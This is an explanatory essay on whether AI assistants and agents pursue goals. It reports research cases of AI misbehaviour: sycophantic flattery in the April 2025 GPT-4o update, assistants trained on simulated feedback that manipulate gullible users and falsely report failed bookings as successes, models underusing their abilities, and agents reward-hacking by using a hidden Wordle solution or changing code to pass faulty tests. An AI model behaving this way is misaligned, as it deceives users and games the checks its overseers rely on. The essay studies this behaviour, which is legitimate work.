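A pretrained model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, because both occur in the text it learned from. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT through further training, part of which uses people's ratings of its replies. In pretraining, the model's prediction doesn't change the next word in the text, but a rating depends on what the assistant wrote. The assistant therefore gets training feedback on at least one effect of its outputs, which is how people react to them. This could lead people to say that it wants approval.

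### From a rating to a change in the weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a pretrained model to imitate good replies. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, and the score for each reply combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

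People can't rate every reply that a model writes in training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. If people have compared pairs of replies, the reward model learns to give each reply a score *r* such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The assistant can then train on scores for replies that nobody has read.

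A rating reflects only what the rater knows when giving it. Someone who gets friendly but wrong advice about her taxes may click "thumbs up" and discover the mistake a year later. Her rating records her reaction to the advice, not its effect on her tax bill. Training an assistant on such ratings is like training the bank's loan program on whether applicants liked its answers instead of whether they repaid.

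### One reply or a whole conversation

OpenAI's description fits a method that scores each reply on its own. Under this method, each new prompt comes from a collection, and the assistant's last reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. This is like Butlin's row of slot machines. The assistant can learn which replies score well, but training doesn't reward it for using one reply to bring about another.

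Within a single reply, though, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the final score affects the probability of every word. Training can therefore favour an opening sentence because of the ending it leads to, as when writing out the steps of a calculation makes the right answer more likely. So instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense can develop even here, but only towards results within the same reply.

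Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies lets training favour a reply for its effect on later ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for a job application letter. If the assistant writes one immediately, she rates it 6 out of 10 and rates the later revision 6 as well. If the assistant first asks about her experience, she rates that reply 4 but rates the better letter that follows 9. Writing immediately scores higher on the first reply alone, 6 to 4, but asking first scores higher when the ratings are added up, 13 to 12. Adding up the ratings would also favour a first reply that made her easier to please by misleading her.

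Developers may also select for longer-term effects without training on them. Before a launch, OpenAI tries new versions on a small number of users and compares ratings, preferences and usage patterns. A version whose replies kept people coming back could do well in such a comparison. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among programs could reveal incentives that ordinary training left hidden. The selection pressure at OpenAI is probably much weaker, since it made only five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year.

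### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released one of these updates on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

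The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes meant to improve its use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

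This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the improvement afterwards doesn't show which change had caused the trouble. It is clearer that users' approval contributed to the training score and also to the decision to launch, because the people who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

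OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should make quick flattery less rewarding. But if OpenAI does this by scoring replies on what users do weeks later, training could begin to favour replies because of how they change the user, which is harder to notice than flattery.

### Selected for approval, or wanting it

The claims that GPT-4o wanted approval and that training selected it for approval both explain its flattery, but they imply different behavior if flattery stopped working. An assistant that wanted approval would presumably stop complimenting a user who plainly hated it and try another way to win approval. If training had only made compliments more likely, the assistant might keep giving them.

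*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) draws a similar distinction between conditioned and tactical deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff is tactical because it depends on what she expects her opponent to believe. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is obviously sceptical, the conditioned explanation looks better.

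They also compare the suggestion that a language model's goal is to reduce its training error with the suggestion that an animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution selected animals for fitness, but animals pursue food and mates without thinking about fitness. Similarly, training may select an assistant's behaviour for approval without giving the assistant the goal of winning approval. Nothing GPT-4o did, on OpenAI's accounts of the episode, has to be explained by its wanting approval, so saying that it did adds predictions without evidence for them.

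Selection for approval may only partly explain a chat assistant's sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but the finding didn't replicate on OpenAI's pretrained models. People flatter one another in writing, so a model could have learned some of its sycophancy before anyone rated it.

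### Training on simulated users

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on users' ratings could produce. The experiments started with small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users. Some users told a chatbot therapist about their problems, and others asked for political opinions, advice about a risky choice or help with a booking. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this.

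The simulated users rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. When all the users rewarded bad behaviour, it appeared within a few rounds. The therapy assistant encouraged drug use and theft, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

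In the therapy conversations, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The assistant could read a short description of each user, and the descriptions of this 2% portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. It learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

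The conversations about risky choices had two turns, so they bear on whether an assistant can learn to use one reply to affect the rating of another. Training treated every reply in a high-scoring conversation as a good example, so an early reply could get credit for a later rating. Simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned not to mention the dangers, which made users much more likely to take the risk. Training therefore favoured replies for their later effects, although Williams and colleagues admit the setup was unrealistic. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and there was no significant further increase in harmful behaviour.

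A simple rule, rather than a plan, could lead the assistant to target gullible people. In a follow-up, the only visible difference between the two kinds of user was that one liked red and the other liked blue. The assistant learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. The rule "encourage people who like red" is a conditioned response, and following it requires no idea of what anyone is thinking.

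Another version gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded to it. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the users who rewarded harmful behavior and 20% of the others. The assistant was using within-run feedback, which is closer to watching the owner's face, but it could still have learned a fixed rule for each kind of response. A better test would be to stop training the assistant, have the users who liked red respond angrily to encouragement, and see whether it changed its behavior.

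The researchers also had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. Taken literally, this reasoning suggests a goal of helping people rather than collecting ratings. But Williams and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies.

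### When the assistant can't tell who wants what

Real users seldom say that they want flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with simulated users whose emotional state at the end of a conversation determined the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0 to 50%. They tested the assistant on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who behaved badly. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

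The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. After training without any validation-seekers, the figure was 34% to 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The assistant also became more likely to side with posters who weren't at fault.

To find out whether the assistant had become worse at recognizing fault, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of blameless posters it sides with, *F* is the share of at-fault posters it sides with, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

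*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

*d′* measures how well the assistant distinguishes the two groups, and *c* measures how reluctant it is to side with anyone. For the original model, *H* was 0.61 and *F* was 0.34, which gives a *d′* of about 0.69 and a *c* of about 0.07. In the ratings from one of the two language models that judged the replies, raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 percentage points lowered *c* by 0.46 and slightly raised *d′*. The assistant became more willing to side with people but still distinguished the two groups about as well.

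The share of at-fault posters the assistant sided with rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no such request. An assistant that wanted each user's approval should have been more candid with people who asked for candour, so the result is better explained by a general habit of siding with people. This evidence isn't decisive, because the original model hardly responded to such requests either, and the assistant may have lacked the skill to adjust.

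When Zhang and colleagues let the assistant see users' goals during training, the result was closer to what Williams and colleagues had found. The assistant sided with at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and was harder on at-fault posters with other goals. The reward was the same whether or not the assistant could see users' goals, so what it learned depended on what it could see about them. All these users were simulated, and whether real users would have the same effect remains untested.

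### Inferring beliefs and goals together

An approval-seeking assistant might also side with people who ask for honesty because it believes they still prefer to hear that they are right, as they often do. Smith and colleagues describe the general difficulty of inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We are fairly sure that animals want food and safety, so we can tell what a dog believes about an unattended sandwich from how it behaves nearby. We don't independently know a language model's beliefs or its goals.

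Suppose an assistant tells a woman who was at fault in a quarrel that she did nothing wrong. It may believe this and be trying to be accurate, or it may believe the opposite and be trying to please or comfort her. Training left *d′* intact, which is evidence that the assistant could still tell who was at fault. But an assistant that had become more lenient about everyone's faults would also side with more people and still rank them by fault as accurately as before. Training would then have changed its beliefs, possibly without changing its goal.

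With people, we can compare words with deeds. If an engineer says a bridge is safe but always takes a longer route to avoid it, her driving is better evidence of what she believes. Smith and colleagues point out that we can't make this comparison for an assistant that only converses, because all its actions are statements. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a test of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, sided with the user whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. When a model tells both parties to a quarrel that they are right, neither statement is better evidence than the other of what it believes.

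The booking assistant of Williams and colleagues is a slightly better case, since its input contained the error message when it told the user that the booking had succeeded. This still doesn't show whether it was trying to make the user believe something false or had learned that announcements of success get good ratings. Smith and colleagues suggest studying systems that take actions, such as coding programs, because what these systems do can contradict what they say.

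### Whether assistants learn while people use them

Praising a deployed model during a chat doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Developers usually collect feedback for months, then train and release a new version. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects its suggestions. If a chat assistant also kept learning from its users, its weights could change when flattery stopped working.

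The closest real example is also a coding assistant. Cursor, a programming software company, turns users' interactions with its Composer model into reward signals and can produce a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described this process in March 2026. Each version presumably stays fixed while people use it, and the next version learns from the results.

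According to a summary on daily.dev, the model in this faster loop learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions and to avoid negative rewards by issuing faulty commands. No developer of a general chat assistant appears to have announced that it updates its model through such a loop.

### The network, the character or the training

Even if a goal of pleasing people explains an assistant's behaviour, what has that goal is disputed. It could be the trained network, the character whose lines the network writes, or the network together with its training.

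*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues for attributing goals to the character the model plays. In a toy experiment, Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 generated articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each by a single author. Some authors believed a set of statements A, some believed a different set B, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-author and 33% with a B-author, while the rest were consistent only with an author who believed everything.

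A simple classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the model's internal state at the fifth of an article's ten statements. When Andreas set the internal state to its average for A-authors, the model produced A-statements 89% of the time. The model as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but within an article it represented an author who might have them. He concludes that the beliefs and goals we find in language models belong to the agents a model represents in a particular context, much as the simulator account attributes a smuggler's plan to the smuggler.

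Training on ratings weakens this argument. If Andreas had then rewarded only A-statements, nearly every article would have favoured A, and we could naturally say that the network did too. Ratings similarly push the assistant towards the same approving character across many different conversations. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on conversations in Chinese and tested it on posts in English, so its tendency to side with people extended beyond the conversations that had produced it.

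The network might still be playing one character by default. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. When they gave it more obviously fictional roles, such as a secret agent, it almost always called itself Gemini again once they told it to stop role-playing. So a prompt can replace the usual character, sometimes quite thoroughly. Researchers could tell a sycophantic assistant that it is a blunt examiner and see whether it still flatters people. If it does, the tendency isn't limited to the usual character.

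Kenton and colleagues would look for the goal in the network together with its training, and an experiment by Williams and colleagues supports this view. When a second model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings. Training no longer rewarded those lies, and the assistant learned to get good ratings by talking users out of booking instead.

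The evidence best supports attributing the goal of getting good ratings to the training process. If users came to dislike flattery, we would expect retraining on their ratings to produce a less flattering assistant. If the frozen network had the same goal, we would expect it to make that change without retraining, and none of these experiments shows that. Within a single conversation, it may still be useful to say that the character is trying to please the user, as long as nobody expects that goal to persist when the prompt changes.

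## Language-model agents that see the results of their actions

None of the experiments with chat assistants showed a frozen model finding a new way to please people when flattery stopped working. A chat assistant has little chance to do this, because it rarely finds out during a conversation whether its advice worked. A language-model agent gets much more feedback, because it acts through tools (for example, by running code), reads the results and then acts again, with the same weights throughout.

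If an agent keeps changing what it does until it gets a particular result, it is reasonable to say that result is its goal. But agents often fail, and a failure could mean that the agent can't do the task, isn't really trying, or does it unreliably.

### A fixed model in a loop

The software around the model, often called a harness, runs the loop. At each step it assembles a text from the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The model reads this text and writes the next action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) writes the model's part as

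*a*_t ~ π_θ( · | *c*(*s*_t))

Here θ stands for the weights, *s*_t is the state of the run at step *t*, *c* is the harness's rule for turning that state into text, and *a*_t is the action the model picks. The policy stays fixed during a run, but the result of each action changes its input.

The paper argues that the model is open loop and can correct mistakes only through the feedback path that the harness builds. It concludes that upgrading the model doesn't improve an agent's response once something has gone wrong. But the response depends on the model too, because two models can do very different things with the same error message, though neither can react to a message that the harness throws away.

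Using tools doesn't guarantee feedback. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes HuggingGPT as open loop because its language model plans all its calls to other AI models from the user's request, and the results don't change the plan. Such a system can have a wide output channel and still get as little feedback during a run as the loan program.

### Running code without seeing the result

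In *Run, Read Back, Refine*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback helps an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. They work for Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker, and were testing their own system. The agent could search the software's documentation and run code. It attempted 449 tasks five times each, with about 42 minutes allowed per attempt. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only what it saw after running code.

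| What the agent saw | Tasks solved | Tool calls per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 43.2 | 11.4 |
| Full results | 76.5% | 25.6 | 9.2 |

An agent with no way to run code solved 68.6% of the tasks, so running code without seeing the result barely helped. Seeing only "pass" or "fail", which carries at most one bit of information, made the agent work much longer but raised its success rate by only about 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues treat this gain as a secondary finding because it is so small. An agent that knows only that its script failed has a reason to try again but doesn't know what to change.

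*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three models that planned how to control machines with several components. With full feedback, they succeeded 76.4%, 81.4% and 87.9% of the time. A version that kept the same feedback routes but sent simpler messages had the second-lowest success rate of the four versions tested.

Feedback can also arrive too late. On one group of 158 tasks, Liu and colleagues showed the agent the result of its previous run of code instead of its latest one. The agent solved 73.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.5% when it saw current results and 73.4% when it saw none.

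The paper's main figure is a much larger gain of 56.8 points, measured from a model with no tools, which solved 19.7% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this gain to better observation, but most of it doesn't require feedback, since an agent that could read documentation but not run code reached 68.6%. Documentation describes the software, not the effects of the agent's own actions. However, this agent's documentation included notes from earlier test runs, so the distinction between documentation and feedback is slightly less clear.

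The agent's response to losing the documentation search is a better sign of a goal. On the same 158 tasks, it used the code tool to inspect the software's own descriptions of its functions in 86.7% of attempts, up from 49.0%, and still solved 73.4% of the tasks. Losing the search hurt the agent's performance more in another design program that offers no such descriptions. Ernest Nagel counts reaching the same result by another route as one of the marks of a goal-directed system. This frozen model did that, unlike the frozen DQN with a reversed joystick.

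### Unable, or not trying

Even with full results, the agent failed almost a quarter of the time. A success rate can't tell us whether an agent failed for lack of ability or because it didn't use the ability it had. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues separate these by comparing each model with itself. They measure the abilities a task needs, work out the best result those abilities allow, and compare the model's actual result with it:

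goal-directedness = (actual result − chance result) / (best result its abilities allow − chance result)

As an invented example, suppose that acting at random scores 0.2, an agent's abilities would allow 0.6, and it actually scores 0.5. It has made 0.3 of a possible gain of 0.4, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A more capable agent that scores 0.6 when it could score 1.0 does better on the task but uses less of its ability, so its goal-directedness is lower, at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

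The tasks involved three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Repeated measurements make it easier to identify the tallest blocks. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8 cm, a single reading of each will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, while averaging four readings of each cuts this to about 5%.

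The researchers tested how well a model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block and recording its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and stacked them. The average height of the simulated towers is the height that the model's abilities allow.

Another task gave the model the heights and asked it to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers step by step, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear in the reply. The last task combined all of this but did not give the model the heights. In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on each task, 30 times with each number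 of blocks.

Most of the models performed worse than their abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining gap on the tasks that required measurement was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking any more.

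Longer text doesn't fully explain why the models did worse on the larger tasks. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same small tasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organize the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, although neither message contained any information about blocks.

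These results are good evidence that the models often used less than their full ability, but they don't show why. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which would compete with careful measuring, and the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that also held back on the small tasks would look less able and therefore more goal-directed. If the agent in the invented example could have scored 0.8 but showed only enough ability for 0.6, its true goal-directedness score would be 0.5 instead of 0.75. The experiment also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the results of their own actions, so its findings may not apply to current agents.

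The score becomes unreliable when a system's actions barely matter. If chance gives 0.20 and full ability gives 0.22, a 0.01 error in measuring the result changes the score by 0.5. In the maze with no cheese, the score would be undefined, which seems right because the mouse has no way to show what it is trying to do.

Limited ability can also hide a harmful aim. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer for "blind goal-directedness", the tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible or safe. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, showed an intention to act this way in 84.4% of cases but completed the undesirable action in only 21.1%. The figures for LLaMA-3.2-11B were 88.8% and 17.7%. Someone who looked only at completed actions would conclude these models were fairly safe, and might be surprised by a more capable model with the same tendency.

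### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behavior and the internal workings of a maze-solving agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights are public. It chose a best available move 97% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 79% of the time in 15-by-15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the exit, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the agent relying on simple habits, such as always heading for the top of the map.

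The researchers then added a key to some mazes. The agent fetched the key and got out every time a locked door blocked the way. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. If two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

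The goal of reaching the exit therefore predicts most of the agent's moves, but it doesn't explain the agent's tendency to move towards keys. This tendency doesn't look like a second goal. An agent that also wanted keys should have taken the route with the key almost every time, since doing so had no downside. But the agent made too many mistakes in these mazes for that argument to be decisive.

The classifier that reconstructed the agent's map of the maze usually placed the exit within two squares of its true position, but it was imprecise about the walls. Another classifier predicted the agent's plan from the model's activity. It got the next move right 42% of the time using activity from just before the written reasoning, and 66% using activity from just after. Longer plans were easier to predict from the earlier activity, which gave the first five moves exactly right 7% of the time, compared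 with about 0.1% for guessing.

So the model's activity contains information about the exit and, to some extent, the route, but it is less clear that the model uses this information in the form the classifiers found. The agent's moves generally matched the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction can't be all that guides the agent. When the researchers altered the activity in one layer, at the kind of position where the classifiers had read the map, the agent's choices didn't change. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the move.

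Healthy volunteers helped doctors interpret the scans of brain-injured patients. The nearest substitute for a language model is to alter its internal activity and observe what it does. So far, this method has given only weak support for the claim that the agent's internal maps and plans guide its actions.

### When nobody sets the goal

In all of these experiments, people gave the agent its goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let language models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In a game about alchemy, each player repeatedly picked one of six potions and tried to make it by choosing ingredients in the right order. Players then saw whether the attempt had worked. After 144 free choices, they took a surprise test on all six potions.

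The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times. One of the models, Centaur, had been trained on psychology experiments.

| | Success on chosen potions | Repeated the previous choice | Success in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 93% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 94% | 19% |
| Centaur | 26% | 35% | 17% |
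| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 93% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. Its median test score was 17%, the score of a player who knows one of the six recipes. Molinaro and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, or exploiting a known solution to collect positive feedback. That description assumes that the point of the game was to learn every recipe. Nobody had told the players about the test, and a player whose goal was to make whichever potion it picked would have done very well by repeating one recipe. The experiment shows that GPT-5 chose differently from most people, but it does not show that GPT-5 had a goal and failed to reach it.

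Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept choosing the same potion and failing to make it. In every game, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. No potion had more than 24 possible recipes, so trying each recipe once would have produced the potion within 24 attempts. Claude had 144 attempts, yet in at least half of its games it never succeeded. The game reported every failure, but these reports seem to have had little effect on what Claude tried next, so it doesn't seem to have acted in a closed loop.

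When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, Claude's success rate rose to 45%. So the model could search for a recipe, at least under some descriptions. By the reasoning of Everitt and colleagues, it seems to have had this ability in the potion game but not used it. But the wording may also have affected whether the model recognized what kind of problem it faced, in which case the ability itself depended on the description.

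### Consistent and scattered errors

GPT-5 and Claude each behaved in much the same way from one game to the next. Other failures are different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no stable goal at all. They give a model the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and split its average error into two parts:

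error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For coding tasks, the researchers record which automatic tests each attempt passes. Suppose an agent passes a particular test with probability *p*. Its average error on that test is 1 − *p*, of which (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance. Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*. An agent that always fails the test therefore has an error-incoherence of 0, and one that passes it 60% of the time has 0.6. With many tests, the figure is roughly the chance that, if we picked one of the agent's failures at random, another attempt would pass the same test. (The paper doesn't put it this way.)

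An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should make errors in the same direction every time, and these show up as bias. If the agent does something different on each attempt, its errors show up as variance, and no single goal seems to explain them.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on several sets of questions and, for some models, on coding tasks. Errors were less consistent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same task also had less consistent errors than shorter ones, so task difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisier. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like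 industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These measurements don't establish that longer runs cause scattered errors, since a run may be long because something has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly less scattered for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Consistent errors also don't reliably indicate a wrong goal. In one of the chip-design tasks, Liu and colleagues' agent had to open a layout, a drawing of a chip's physical shapes, but in all five runs it asked the software for a circuit diagram instead. That error is pure bias, but the obvious explanation is a mistaken belief about the software. The mouse with reversed steering would show the same kind of bias.

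Scattered errors are also unreliable evidence that a system has no stable goal. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their consistent errors (bias) shrank much faster than their scattered errors (variance). The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. If so, these models made scattered errors even though they had a stable goal.

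Behavior that serves a stable goal can also look inconsistent to someone who measures the wrong thing. A burglar who wants any unlocked house will enter a different one each night, and someone who recorded only the addresses would find no pattern. Similarly, an agent that wanted to finish a coding task quickly might skip different parts on each attempt and so fail different tests.

A lack of feedback also produces scattered results. Suppose a robot walks towards a door, and each step adds a random sideways error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After 100 steps without correction, the standard deviation of its position is 10 cm. If the robot sees how far off course it is and removes half of that distance at each step, the standard deviation stays at about 1.2 cm. The robot aims for the same door in both cases. Hägele and colleagues point out more generally that variance builds up over a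 run unless something corrects it. Scattered results are therefore weak evidence against a goal in a system that gets little feedback, and better evidence in one that can see and fix its errors.

The chip-design agent is a real example. With Cadence Virtuoso, one of the design programs, 73 attempts ran out of time without producing a script. In 61 of these cases, the agent solved the same task on another attempt. Only 0.2% of Virtuoso's error messages gave a line number, compared with 88.6% in another program. Liu and colleagues report that the agent rewrote whole scripts because it couldn't locate the fault. Nothing suggests that it had a different goal in the failed attempts.

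Error-incoherence is also a proportion, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If training reduced a model's squared bias from 0.30 to 0.03 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.07, its error-incoherence would rise from 25% to 70%, although the model had become steadier. The prediction about industrial accidents depends on what developers reward. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives fitted their test tasks well. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would make up most of the error as models improve. GPT-4o's flattery, which followed a change in its reward signals, was a failure of that kind.

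### When the feedback points the wrong way

Feedback helps an agent correct itself, but only towards whatever the feedback measures. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the developers intended, usually happens during training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a second form, in which the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to feedback that accumulates in its context. Pan and colleagues had already written in 2024 about the pressure that feedback exerts within a single context.

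*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in which they remembered the earlier games. The solution was hidden where a model could find it. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. They often won and lost several games before first using the hidden solution, and then almost always used it again. Two other models never used it in this experiment.

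The paper calls this behaviour "addictive", but the models may have kept cheating because, having found the answers once, they knew where to look. Part of the pattern could also appear if no game affected the next. If half of the series involved cheating in every game and the other half in none, the cheating rate after a first offence would be 100%, against 50% overall. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in many series the cheating started late. More plausibly, the models discovered something during the run and used it. That fits the goal of winning better than the goal of working out the word from the clues, although both goals would have led to much the same moves until the model found the solution.

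Faulty feedback can help distinguish between possible goals in a similar way. *COBALT* (2026) gave models that were writing code the results of tests, some of which were wrong, and let them change their programs but not the tests. If a correct program fails a faulty test, an agent that wants correct code should leave the program alone, while an agent that wants to pass tests should change it. Even the latest models in the study often followed incorrect feedback, and training with faulty tests reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

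But an agent whose goal is correct code may also alter its program because it trusts the test more than its own work. Tests are usually right, so this would often be sensible. As with an assistant that tells someone she did nothing wrong in a quarrel, the goal is hard to infer from the behavior, which also depends on the system's beliefs. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty about those beliefs by showing the agent proof that a particular test is wrong and asking it for a correct program. If it accepted the proof and still changed its program to pass that test, it would be hard to argue that its goal was correct code.
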